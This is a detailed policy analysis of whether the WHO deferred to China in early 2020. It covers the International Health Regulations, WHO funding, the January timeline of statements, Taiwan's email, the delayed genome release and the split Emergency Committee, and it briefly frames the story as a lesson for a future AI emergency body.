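# Did the WHO Defer to China in Early 2020? The Dispute, the Funding Withdrawals and the Lesson for an AI Emergency Body

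## What can the WHO do when an outbreak begins inside a member state?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations' specialized agency for health. In January and February 2020, as a new coronavirus spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan, its leaders publicly praised China's response while some of its staff complained privately that China was withholding data. Critics called the praise deference to a powerful government. Defenders answered that the WHO could not compel China to share information and had no better way to get it. The United States stopped its payments to the WHO in 2020 and has since left the organization. The dispute also matters to people who want a similar body for emergencies caused by artificial intelligence (AI), since such an emergency could begin inside an equally powerful state. Much of the dispute depends on what the WHO had the legal power to do in 2020.

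### Who runs the WHO, and who pays for it

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) divides the organization's work among three organs. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all member states, sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. Each member has one vote, regardless of its size or how much it pays, and none has a veto. The Executive Board has 34 people, each designated by a state that the Assembly has elected for a three-year term. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by the Director-General. People call any of these "the WHO", which causes some confusion, because the dispute over early 2020 is almost entirely about the secretariat and its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health and foreign minister.

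Any member state may propose candidates for Director-General. The Board screens them and nominates up to three, and the Assembly chooses one by secret ballot, according to WHO's *Frequently asked questions* (2026). The term is five years, renewable once. Before the 2017 race, the Board picked one candidate and the Assembly confirmed the choice, according to Devex's *What kind of leader does WHO need next?*. Tedros won in 2017 and again in 2022, and his second term ends on 15 August 2027 (WHO, 2026). In January 2020 he was therefore halfway through his first term and would need governments' votes to get another. That gave him an incentive to avoid making enemies, but the incentive was spread across many governments. China had one vote among more than 190, and a secret ballot makes it hard for any government to check that others voted as they promised. China has recently joined the Board, according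 to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Executive Board adopts process for election of next Director General*, which gives it a say in the shortlist for Tedros's successor as one of 34 members.

The WHO's money comes in two forms. Assessed contributions are the dues that each member must pay. The United Nations calculates the scale, mainly from each country's gross domestic product, and the Assembly approves it every two years, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*. Voluntary contributions are whatever governments, foundations and others give beyond that. By the WHO's figures, dues cover less than 20% of the total budget, and in 2022–2023 donors tightly earmarked 87% of the voluntary money for particular programmes. On those figures, donors had already decided the use of roughly 70% of what the WHO spent. Only 6.6% of the voluntary money came with no conditions.

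Voluntary gifts give a state more leverage over the WHO than dues do, because it can choose not to renew a gift. It owes its dues even if it dislikes what the Director-General has said, and it can lose its vote in the Assembly if it stops paying them. In early 2020, the WHO depended heavily on gifts. Member states have since tried to shift the balance towards dues, which made up 16% of the WHO's core budget at the start of the decade. Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* describes a plan to raise that share to 50% by 2030.

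### From the first report to the declaration

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) is the treaty that sets the rules for outbreaks. States agreed to it after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and it came into force in 2007. It binds every WHO member that does not opt out within a set period, so no parliament has to ratify it first. Member states amended the IHR in 2024, but the original text applied in 2020. Its stated purpose is to control the international spread of disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". The second aim appears repeatedly in the later articles.

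**Notification (Article 6).** The process starts with the implicated state, meaning the state in whose territory the emergency began. Its officials assess the event with a decision instrument, a sort of flow chart annexed to the treaty, which puts four questions to them:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
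4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new subtypes of influenza, automatically count as potential international emergencies. Pneumonia of unknown cause was not on that list, so whether China had to notify the WHO of the Wuhan outbreak depended on the answers to the questions.

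National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event once it is reported to them, and then 24 hours to notify the WHO, according to *COVID-19*, the May 2021 review of the international response by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. A government can therefore follow the rules and still take three days to notify the WHO after the news reaches the capital. It can take much longer if local officials are slow to pass the news up or the government is slow to finish its assessment, because the 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first sick patient. The WHO can watch for outbreaks and form its own view of them, but it cannot carry out the state's assessment for it.

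After notifying, the state must keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information. This includes, "where possible", case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, numbers of cases and deaths, conditions affecting the spread, and the measures taken. The article does not name virus samples or genetic sequences, and the duty covers only information "available to" the state, so a government that wants to withhold something has some room to argue.

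**Information about unusual events (Article 7).** Article 7 closes part of that gap. If a state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may amount to an international emergency, it must give the WHO "all relevant public health information", whatever the event's origin or source. This covers laboratory accidents and deliberate releases as well as viruses from animal markets. Under Article 8, however, a state with too little information to complete the decision instrument "may" keep the WHO advised but does not have to. Because the government makes the first judgment, it can present the same ambiguous cluster of cases either as an unusual event that it must report or as an unclear one that it may choose not to report.

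**Reports from other sources (Article 9).** The WHO may use news reports, disease-alert websites, tips from doctors or messages from other countries, and it needs nobody's permission to collect and assess them. As far as practicable, other states must tell the WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as a sick traveller who has brought the disease in. Before "taking any action" on an unofficial report, the WHO must consult the state where the outbreak is reported and try to obtain verification from it, but the treaty does not require that state's agreement before the WHO acts.

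**Verification (Article 10).** A verification request is a formal demand that a state confirm or deny a reported event. The WHO can send one without the state's consent, and must send one when an unofficial report suggests a possible international emergency. Within 24 hours, the state must provide the public health information it has and either reply to the request or at least acknowledge it. The WHO must also offer to help assess the outbreak, which may include sending experts to the site.

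If the state turns the offer down, the WHO may share what it knows with other states "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk", while taking the refusing state's views into account. The WHO itself decides whether the risk justifies sharing. The prospect of disclosure is about the most pressure the IHR allow the WHO to put on a government that refuses help. But the WHO can only share information it already has, and a state that refuses help has probably not supplied much.

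**Passing information on (Article 11).** As a general rule the WHO must send all states, in confidence, whatever they need in order to respond to a risk. For information that a state has supplied through notification or consultation, however, there is a hold. Unless the state agrees otherwise, the WHO may not make that information generally available to other governments until one of these conditions applies:

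- the Director-General has declared an international emergency;
- the WHO has confirmed international spread;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international control measures.

The WHO must consult the affected state before releasing information about an outbreak, but the state has no veto. Once the WHO has properly shared the information with other governments, it may also publish it if other information about the outbreak is already public and people need an authoritative account.

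The hold does not cover unofficial reports, which the WHO is supposed to make available to states, so the secretariat can share a newspaper article more freely than the government's own case counts. There is a reason for the hold, since a government may send fewer early figures if it expects them all to be circulated worldwide immediately, but it means the best information is the most restricted in the first days, when it would be most useful.

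**The declaration (Article 12).** In 2020, the WHO's highest formal alarm was to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and that may require a coordinated international response.

The Director-General first forms a preliminary view on whether there is an emergency and consults the implicated state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, and the state may put its case to the committee. The Director-General makes the final decision after considering the state's information, the decision instrument, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the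 risks of harm to health, spread and disruption to traffic. Directors-General have nearly always followed the committee's advice, but they are not legally required to, and the implicated state has no legal power to block a declaration.

The WHO can declare a PHEIC over a state's objection. This is its strongest independent power, and much of the later argument depends on it. But under Article 12 the Director-General decides using the information the WHO has received, and the article identifies the affected state as the main source. A government that cannot veto a declaration can therefore still hinder one by withholding information.

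Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations under Article 15, which may address the state with the outbreak, all other states or both. They can range from reviewing travellers' histories to quarantine, exit screening and refusal of entry. The Director-General does not need the consent of the state with the outbreak, but must consider its views and must not recommend measures that restrict trade and travel more than alternatives that would work. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The treaty defines them as "non-binding advice", so any government may ignore them, including that of the state with the outbreak.

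A declaration also lifts the Article 11 hold on confidential information and lets the WHO offer the implicated state further help, but it adds no power of inspection. The Constitution allows the WHO to give emergency aid only "upon the request or acceptance of Governments", and the IHR likewise have the WHO offer teams on the ground or states request them. In July 2021 the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan as part of the search for the origin of the virus, and Chinese officials refused, according to The China Project's *China rejects WHO plan for Wuhan lab audits* (2021). A month earlier, a reporter had asked Mike Ryan, the head of the WHO's emergencies programme, how the agency would compel China to be more open. Ryan replied that the WHO "doesn't have the power to compel anyone in this regard", according to Reuters' *WHO official says can't force China to give more information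 on COVID-19* (2021).

The secretariat also cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. The duties in Articles 6, 7 and 10 are legally binding, but there is no fine or other penalty for breaching them. The nearest thing to a sanction is in the Constitution, which lets the Assembly suspend a member's votes and services for unpaid dues or "in other exceptional circumstances". The other governments make that decision, not the Director-General, and cutting off WHO services to a country during an outbreak could make the outbreak harder to contain.

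The Independent Panel called the IHR "a conservative instrument" that constrains rapid action more than it helps. That seems right about the speed of the alarm, but the text leaves the secretariat one freedom. Although Article 11 limits what the WHO may do with information it has received, nothing in Articles 5 to 12 forbids the Director-General to say in public that a government has not answered a request, or has answered it badly. Saying so might lose the WHO whatever cooperation it still had, which is a reason for keeping quiet.

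### Deference, capture and lack of power

People use "the WHO deferred to China" to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Deference means softening, delaying or withholding what the agency's own evidence supports in order to keep a state's goodwill. To show deference, a critic must establish what the secretariat knew at the time, that it said or did less than this knowledge warranted, and that it held back to keep the government's goodwill. Praise that officials sincerely believed would not count, even if it was badly mistaken, nor would silence about something they did not know.

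Capture is a stronger charge because it means that the state controls what the agency decides. The standard for judging it is Article 37 of the WHO Constitution, which forbids the Director-General and staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government" and commits each member not to try to influence them. Evidence of capture would be something like an instruction that the secretariat obeyed, or a run of decisions that favored the state even when the agency had nothing to gain from pleasing it. Tedros's later conduct fits capture poorly. In March 2021 he suggested that a WHO-convened mission had not looked hard enough at the possibility of a laboratory leak, and the proposal for audits in July angered Beijing again, as The China Project noted. This is weak evidence about January 2020, because an agency can become more willing to challenge a state after a year of criticism.

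The third possibility is that the secretariat would have acted, or would have known more, if the law had given it the power. Lawrence Gostin, who directs a WHO-affiliated centre on health law at Georgetown University, leaned towards this view when he spoke to the Associated Press (2021) about the search for the origins of the virus. He said China had "stonewalled" the WHO, and one of the remedies he named was to revise international health law to give the agency the powers it needs.

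A rough test for separating lack of power from the other two is whether a Director-General who cared nothing for China's goodwill could have taken a given step. Such a Director-General still could not have sent a team to Wuhan uninvited or obtained patient records that officials would not hand over. But they could have declared a PHEIC, provided the evidence was good enough, and left the praise out of a press conference, since the IHR does not require praise.

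The test will not sort every case, because a lack of power can itself lead an agency to defer. An agency that can't compel anyone to share data has a reason to flatter whoever holds it. The WHO's defenders say more or less that it flattered China to get access. Whether that was sensible depends on what the secretariat knew in those weeks, what it told other governments, and what it got from China in return.

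## What did the WHO know in January 2020, and what did it tell the world?

The WHO (2020) later put most of its public statements from those weeks into a dated chronology. What its staff said to each other is known mainly from one investigation, the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), published on 2 June and based on recordings of internal WHO meetings from January, internal documents and dozens of interviews.

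The recordings are good evidence, but they have limits. To protect their sources, the reporters could not give the WHO the audio or written transcripts, and the WHO and the officials named in the story declined to answer questions without them. Outsiders see only the remarks the reporters chose, often without an exact date. People complaining in a meeting also tend to speak more strongly than they would write in a report. Still, in the reply that the Associated Press printed, the WHO did not dispute any of the quotations. It said that its staff had followed the organization's rules and had "frank and forthright conversations" with governments.

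By date, the two records compare as follows.

| Date (2019–2020) | What the WHO had received or suspected | What it said in public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | A bulletin on a Wuhan website, a report on a disease-alert service, and enquiries from several health authorities | Nothing |
| 1–2 January | No recorded answer to its requests to China for information | Nothing, though it alerted partner agencies on 2 January |
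| 3–5 January | A Chinese briefing on 3 January: 44 cases, 11 of them severe | A tweet on 4 January; a notice on 5 January citing "no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission" |
| 6–9 January | Too little data to judge how the virus spread, by its own staff's account | On 9 January, that the cause was a new coronavirus, that China had strong capacities, and that more information was needed |
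| 10–12 January | The genome, and some further information from China, but not the detailed patient data it wanted | Guidance for hospitals; on 12 January, that it was "reassured" by China's investigations and there was "no clear evidence" of human transmission |
| 13 January | A confirmed case in Thailand | News of the Thai case |
| 14 January | A suspicion that the virus was spreading within families | At a briefing, that limited human transmission was possible; in a tweet, that China had found "no clear evidence" of it |
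| 15–16 January | A confirmed case in Japan, and cases in Wuhan with no apparent link to the market | That it could not exclude limited human transmission |
| 17–19 January | Informal word, at some point before 20 January, that pneumonia patients were flooding Wuhan's hospitals | On 19 January, that there was evidence of limited human transmission |
| 20–21 January | News, during a visit to Wuhan, of infections among more than a dozen doctors and nurses | On 21 January, that there was "at least some" human transmission |

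### The first six days

The WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December. Its China office found a bulletin about cases of viral pneumonia on the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission's website and sent a translation to the WHO's regional office. A WHO system that scans the web for outbreak news picked up a report of the same cluster on ProMED, a US-based alert service. Several health authorities around the world also wrote to the WHO to ask about the outbreak.

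None of these was a notification from the Chinese government, though the WHO's own accounts have blurred this. In a timeline of April 2020, the WHO wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster. In the version that replaced it in June, the WHO wrote that its country office had "picked up" the statement from the commission's website. WHO's *Milestone* (2024) uses the same words. The lack of a notification caused no delay, since the bulletin was public and the WHO saw it the same day. But the April wording credited China with telling the WHO something the WHO had found itself.

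On 1 January the WHO asked China for more information. Ryan, the emergencies chief, later called this a formal verification request under the IHR (Rev, *World Health Organization Press Conference Transcript April 20*, 2020). On 2 January the WHO's representative in China wrote to the National Health Commission, the country's top medical authority, to repeat the request and offer help. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 3 January. The WHO's chronology lists no earlier response, so either China missed the IHR's 24-hour deadline to reply or the WHO did not record its acknowledgement.

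The WHO tweeted about the cluster on 4 January and issued two notices on 5 January. One went to governments through a restricted website and advised them to take precautions against acute respiratory infections. In the public notice, the WHO (2020) relayed the Chinese investigators' preliminary findings that there was no significant transmission between people and that no health workers had fallen ill. The WHO said it had too little information to determine the overall risk and had asked which laboratory tests China had run. It also said that 44 hospital cases so close together in time and place "should be handled prudently", and it advised against any travel or trade restrictions on China.

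This first notice was reasonably careful. The WHO attributed the finding on transmission to the Chinese team and admitted how little information it had. But the figures were already out of date. Wuhan had reported 59 cases by 5 January, according to the *Threat Assessment Brief* (2020) from ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency.

### Taiwan's email

One of the enquiries of 31 December came from Taiwan, and it later became a large part of the case against the WHO. Taiwan is not a WHO member, because China claims the island and opposes its membership, but it has its own contact point under the IHR. Early that morning its disease control agency, the Taiwan CDC, saw screenshots of laboratory reports and doctors' messages from Wuhan. The agency's deputy head, Lo Yi-chun, suspected something new but could not tell whether the source was reliable, according to TIME's *Taiwan Says It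 Tried to Warn the World About Coronavirus*. Lo had a colleague write to the WHO and to Beijing for more information.

In the four-sentence email, Taiwan's officials wrote that news reports described at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, and that the authorities there believed the illness was not SARS. They added that the samples were still being examined and that "cases have been isolated for treatment" (Taipei Times, *Chen reveals Taiwan’s e-mail to WHO*). They asked the WHO to share any relevant information but did not mention transmission between people.

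In March 2020 Taiwan's foreign ministry said that Taiwan had warned the WHO of possible human-to-human transmission and that the WHO had not made the warning public (Taipei Times, 2020). The US State Department made the same charge. After the WHO denied it, Taiwan published the email it had sent, in Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020). Taiwan CDC argued that health professionals "could discern" a real possibility of human transmission from the email, because Taiwan had written that the patients were in isolation and had used the term "atypical pneumonia", which people in China commonly use to mean SARS. But Taiwan CDC also conceded that it "could not state directly and conclusively" that such transmission had occurred, because Taiwan had no cases of its own.

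Ryan replied on 20 April that the email contained nothing beyond what the news media had already reported, and that the ProMED report had much more detail. He said the WHO had forwarded Taiwan's query to its China office the day it arrived. Tedros added that Taiwan had only asked for clarification, as others had. A WHO spokesperson told TIME that another country and the health authority of a regional bloc had also written that day, and that neither had warned of human-to-human transmission.

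The text of the email favours the WHO's side of the dispute. It is hard to read "atypical pneumonia" as a coded reference to SARS when the next sentence relays the authorities' belief that it was not SARS. The mention of isolation is stronger evidence of a warning, but health experts whom TIME asked disagreed over whether it implied contagion or just sensible caution with an unknown germ. The WHO also published that detail, stating in its public notice of 5 January that all the patients were in isolation. The Taipei Times (2020) reported at the time that Taiwan's officials, too, were passing on Wuhan's assurance in the first week of January that there was "no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission".

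Taiwan's stronger complaint is about what the WHO did afterwards. The WHO replied to its email with a short message saying that it had forwarded the information to expert colleagues. Taiwan began screening passengers on flights from Wuhan that same day, on the assumption that the disease could spread between people. When the WHO then repeated the Chinese findings, Lo told TIME, the Taiwanese assumed "there must have been some verification". Lo later called the WHO a "photocopying machine" for China's claims.

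### The genome

On 5 January, when the WHO told the public that nobody had yet identified the cause, several Chinese laboratories had already decoded the virus's genome, its full genetic sequence. Other countries needed the genome to design tests and to check whether sick travellers had the same virus.

The Associated Press found that a commercial laboratory, Vision Medicals, had pieced together most of the genome by 27 December and shared its data with Wuhan officials. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a state laboratory, had the full sequence by 2 January. *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a companion volume to the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes that sequence as "almost the entire genome". The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had sequenced the virus by 3 January, and a third state laboratory finished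 just after midnight on 5 January.

None of them published. On 3 January the National Health Commission had ordered laboratories, in a confidential notice, to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to designated institutes, and to publish nothing about the virus without government permission.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center, also had a sequence by 5 January. His team submitted it to GenBank, an international database, where it awaited review. The team also told the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and was probably contagious "through respiratory passages", and recommended precautions in public places. On 11 January, with no sign of an official release, the team posted the sequence on virological.org, a website where researchers exchange findings. The three state laboratories then worked through the night and published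 their own sequences on 12 January on GISAID, a database for sharing virus genomes.

Health authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory on 12 January, the day after it published, according to the same investigation. A later investigation, Associated Press' *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous*, dates the closure to as early as 6 January, a day after Zhang wrote a memo urging the authorities to act. The first date makes the closure look like punishment for publishing, but if the second is right, officials closed the laboratory before Zhang published, and he published anyway.

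Chinese officials said that they were protecting laboratory safety and had given the job to several laboratories at once to be sure of the result. They had some reason for caution. During the SARS outbreak some Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed chlamydia, and Peter Daszak, an American disease researcher, told the reporters that a false announcement can do more harm than a late one. Others blamed rivalry, since the China CDC promotes staff partly on publications and its researchers wanted to publish first. The timing of the official release counts against the safety explanation, because the state laboratories needed only about a day to check and publish their sequences once Zhang's was out and could presumably have done so several days earlier.

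The delay held up at least one investigation abroad. On 8 January airport staff in Thailand stopped a feverish woman who had flown in from Wuhan, and by the next day a Thai professor, Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, had part of the sequence of her virus. Supaporn could not show that it was the Wuhan virus without a Chinese genome for comparison. After Zhang's team published its sequence, hers matched it completely, and the WHO announced the case on 13 January. About 600 people caught the virus in the week that the state laboratories held full sequences without releasing them, roughly tripling the number infected.

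The WHO tweeted on 11 January that it had received the sequences from China, and its leaders later repeatedly thanked the Chinese government for sharing them "immediately". In fact, their release had been delayed by more than a week. Before the release, Ryan had said privately that China could make a "huge contribution" by sharing the genetic material at once, so at least one senior official knew that the WHO was still waiting for it. The published extracts do not show that anyone at the WHO knew then about the gag order or the sequences of 2 January.

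### What the staff said in private

WHO staff were most frustrated in the week of 6 January. Maria Van Kerkhove, an American epidemiologist and acting head of the emerging diseases unit, told colleagues that they were "going on very minimal information", too little for proper planning. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said that Chinese officials were giving the WHO news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster.

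On 8 January the *Wall Street Journal* reported that scientists had found a new coronavirus in the Wuhan patients, before either China or the WHO had announced it. Tom Grein, who ran the WHO's acute events team, said the agency looked "doubly, incredibly stupid". Van Kerkhove admitted it was "already late" and said it was critical to push China. Ryan complained that two to three weeks into the outbreak the WHO had no laboratory diagnosis, no breakdown of the patients by age, sex or place, and no epidemic curve, a graph of how many people fall ill each day. Galea said staff had asked for more information formally and informally, "but when asked for specifics, we could get nothing".

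In the second week of January, Ryan said it was time to "shift gears" and press China harder. He saw the SARS outbreak repeating itself, with the WHO "endlessly trying to get updates from China". He wanted the WHO to analyse Chinese data itself to determine whether the virus spread easily between people, and warned of "a lot of finger-pointing at WHO" if things went badly.

The recordings also contain remarks in the WHO's favour. Staff thought Chinese scientists had done "a very good job" of detecting and decoding the virus. When China wanted to approve information before the WHO passed it to other countries, Galea said the WHO could not agree because this would not respect its responsibilities. The reporters concluded that China had withheld information from the WHO and had not colluded with it, contrary to President Trump's allegations at the time.

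The private remarks show that the WHO's staff lacked the data to judge how easily the virus spread, not that they had evidence of human transmission and suppressed it. "No clear evidence" was therefore literally true, but most readers would have taken it to mean that someone had looked properly and found nothing. The WHO's staff knew that nobody outside China had been able to look.

The WHO's public statements varied considerably in how much of this they revealed. On 9 January the WHO (2020) praised China's "strong public health capacities" but also said that it needed more comprehensive information, including on how the disease spread. *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), the WHO's notice of 12 January, is much harder to reconcile with the recordings. In it the WHO said it was "reassured" of the quality of the investigations in Wuhan and of China's "commitment to share information regularly", within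 days of the complaints above. The WHO had received "further detailed information" on 11 and 12 January, which may partly explain the notice's positive tone. But according to the Associated Press, China withheld detailed patient data for at least two more weeks.

The WHO's advice to hospitals was more cautious than its notices. In guidance it began publishing on 10 January, it told health workers to protect themselves against droplets and direct contact when treating patients, and against airborne spread during procedures that throw fine particles into the air. It based this advice on SARS and MERS, two coronavirus diseases that can pass between people. A hospital that followed the guidance would have treated the new disease as contagious.

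### Two statements on 14 January

Van Kerkhove told a press briefing in Geneva on 14 January that "it is certainly possible that there is limited human-to-human transmission". According to the WHO's chronology, she based this on experience with other respiratory viruses. She said that any such transmission was potentially within families and that it was "very clear" that there was no sustained transmission, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *WHO says new China coronavirus could spread, warns hospitals worldwide*. Later that day the WHO posted a tweet that critics have quoted ever since, saying that China's first inquiries into the outbreak had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission".

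Reuters made a reporting error in between. The first version of Reuters' *WHO says new China virus could spread, it's warning all hospitals* (2020) stated as fact that there "has been" limited human-to-human transmission. The Hong Kong site Stand News reported on the confusion at the time. According to 立場新聞's *【武漢肺炎】世衛:新冠狀病毒或已「有限度人傳人」* (2020), the WHO's tweet appeared shortly after 7 p.m. in Hong Kong (noon in Geneva) and Reuters changed its wording to "may have been" at about 8 p.m., so the tweet went out while the overstated version was still circulating.

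The WHO may have meant the tweet as a correction, which would fit the timing, but this is a guess. Both the Associated Press and TIME described the WHO as appearing to backtrack. The tweet did not strictly contradict Van Kerkhove, since transmission could be possible without clear evidence of it. But it was a poor correction, because it gave only the Chinese finding when the WHO's own emergencies chief wanted the data to check that finding. The WHO could have repeated Van Kerkhove's statement that limited transmission was possible but unconfirmed. In its risk assessment the same day, the WHO did say that it needed more investigation to establish whether the virus was passing between people.

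Chinese officials were more worried than they let on. The Associated Press found that the head of the country's health administration held a confidential teleconference that day and ordered preparations for a pandemic. Nothing in the published recordings suggests that the WHO knew about this.

British officials' emails show that at 13:35 London time, after both the tweet and the Reuters correction, an official at Public Health England was still circulating the first Reuters version and asking the WHO what evidence it had. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, had known Van Kerkhove for more than 15 years and considered her "utterly reliable". In *Media reports of possible person to person spread* (Van Tam, 2020), he accepted that the virus was passing between people "by the sound of it". He compared it to the bird flu of 2004, which had spread only in short chains among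 close contacts, and thought that if the report was right, Britain should do "perhaps very little" differently "other than worrying a little bit more".

So the tweet seems to have made little difference to these British officials, who believed the more alarming version and still saw little reason to change course. The idea that transmission was limited did influence them, but it came from Van Kerkhove's briefing, not the tweet. France may have been different. François Godement, an analyst at the Institut Montaigne in Paris, told TIME that French medical authorities had maintained for weeks that there was no proven risk of human transmission, partly because the WHO had repeated China's claims.

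### From suspicion to confirmation

On 16 January the WHO tweeted that some cases did not seem to be linked to the Wuhan seafood market, so it could not exclude limited human-to-human transmission (Science Chronicle, 2020). It still saw no clear evidence of sustained transmission. The cases without a market link mattered because those patients must have caught the virus elsewhere. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response cites two later studies that traced only 55% to 66% of the early laboratory-confirmed cases to the market, and it considers human-to-human transmission in December "very likely". John Mackenzie, a member of the WHO's Emergency Committee, told the Associated Press that human-to-human transmission had been "staring at you in the face".

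People who could get into Wuhan had access to better evidence. Two Taiwanese doctors visited from 13 to 15 January with experts from Hong Kong and Macau. One of them, Chuang Yin-ching, told TIME that officials kept giving unclear answers about transmission, until one admitted that the confirmed cases included two family clusters. In one cluster, a man and his disabled wife were both ill, and she could not have gone to the market, so Chuang concluded that her husband had infected her. Taiwan has said that it gave a summary of the trip to "like-minded countries", which it would not name. TIME does not report whether the WHO received it.

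Liu Yunguo, a senior official in the WHO's Asia office, had studied medicine in Wuhan, and a former classmate told Liu privately that pneumonia patients were flooding the city's hospitals. Wuhan reported no new infections for nearly two weeks in January. Liu flew to Beijing to approach Chinese officials informally and pushed for more experts to visit Wuhan. The reporters heard about the classmate from a public health expert familiar with the matter and did not date the warning, so it is unclear how many of the WHO's public statements came after it.

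On 19 January the WHO's regional office tweeted that there was evidence of limited human-to-human transmission. The next day Zhong Nanshan, who had led a team of Chinese experts to Wuhan, confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO reported this a day before Beijing did, which is evidence against the claim that it only repeated what China had already said.

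The WHO's team, which included Galea, reached Wuhan on 20 January and stayed for two days. Chinese officials told the team about the infected doctors and nurses and, in Galea's words, were now "talking openly and consistently" about human-to-human transmission. They did not let the team see the market and did not answer its questions about the origin of the virus, according to the later Associated Press investigation. They mainly asked the WHO to help them inform the public without causing panic.

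On 21 January the regional office tweeted that the virus was now clearly passing between people to some extent, and it cited the sick doctors and nurses as further evidence. The team still had no "transmission trees", diagrams of who infected whom, and did not know how widely the virus had spread. The Emergency Committee first met on 22 January.

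## Why was the emergency declared on 30 January and not a week earlier?

The Emergency Committee had 16 members, all outside experts (Reuters, in KFF Health News' *WHO Holds Off On Declaring Global Emergency Over Coronavirus*). They met for four and a half hours on 22 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). When a reporter asked that evening whether the vote had been a tie, the chair, French professor Didier Houssin, answered "50, 50, even" (Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript* (2020)). The WHO (2020) later described the outcome as advice that the event was not a PHEIC, so in practice an even split counted as a no. The committee met again the next day and gave the same answer.

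### A committee split in half

At the press conference on 22 January, a journalist from *Science* pointed out that the outbreak seemed to meet the criteria Ryan had just listed, and asked what was holding the committee back. Houssin said the members were unsure how severe the disease was and how easily it spread, and that the information from China was "a little too unprecise" to settle either question. The death rate looked lower than that of SARS or MERS. Ryan had explained that the arrival of a sick traveller abroad matters less than whether that traveller then infects someone there, and Van Kerkhove said the WHO knew of no such infection. She had also seen no evidence of third- or fourth-generation cases, which arise when one patient infects another, who infects a third, and so on.

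That same day, Wuhan's authorities announced that they were shutting down the city's public transport, and Tedros called the committee back to hear why. Houssin said in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Enclencher ou pas l'urgence de portée internationale* that the members did not know whether the closure meant the outbreak had changed in a way they hadn't heard about. On 23 January Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, as well as fourth-generation cases in Wuhan and second-generation cases outside it. The committee saw a preliminary estimate that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others, and an outbreak grows when that figure is above one.

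Houssin said the briefing had reassured the committee, which is a little surprising. China's presentation on Thursday included the long chains of infection that the WHO's experts had not seen on Wednesday, and the committee remained split. Houssin said in Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) that half the members favoured a declaration because cases were rising and the disease was spreading. The others thought it was too early, since there were few cases outside China and the Chinese authorities were making the right efforts.

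China's health ministry presented on both days of the meeting, as Japan, Thailand and South Korea did on their own cases. The WHO's statement does not record whether Chinese officials argued against a declaration, but they had a large influence on the decision either way, because they held most of the evidence. On 22 January, three weeks after the WHO's first request for information, Ryan was still asking for case-by-case data so that the WHO could draw its own epidemic curves and estimate how fast the outbreak was doubling. Half the committee then cited this kind of uncertainty as a reason to wait, so a government can delay a declaration by withholding data, even if it never asks for a delay.

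Houssin denied that politics had come up in the committee, saying it was outside the committee's remit. Philippe Douste-Blazy, a former French health minister who had once sought to become Director-General, told French radio that there was enormous pressure because a declaration would hurt travel and the economy. Tedros said that a declaration has heavy repercussions, including for how the world sees the affected countries and their people. By his own account, then, he thought a Director-General should weigh the harm to China's reputation. Article 12 requires him to consider disruption to traffic, but does not mention reputation.

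### Were the criteria already met?

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, though it acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. The treaty's definition supports this conclusion, since Thailand, Japan and South Korea had all found cases by then, and the definition does not require proof that travellers have infected people abroad. The committee members who wanted to wait seem to have applied a stricter test than the treaty requires, although the treaty also says the event must be "extraordinary", which is a matter of judgement.

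The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wrote in its *Second report on progress* (2021) that it was "not clear" why the emergency committee did not meet until the third week of January, or why it could not agree when it did. The Panel put much of the blame on the International Health Regulations. Under the treaty, information passes slowly through steps for confidentiality and verification, and the text emphasises what governments should not do more than what they should. The Panel thought the WHO should have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people unless the evidence showed otherwise.

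Some committee members called a PHEIC "restrictive and binary", since the Director-General either declares one or does not. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

But the rules don't fully explain why Tedros didn't declare an emergency on 23 January. He could have called a meeting after Thailand confirmed its case on 13 January, and he could lawfully have declared an emergency on the 23rd with the support of half his experts. He followed the formal advice instead. The record of 22 and 23 January is consistent with either ordinary caution or deference to China.

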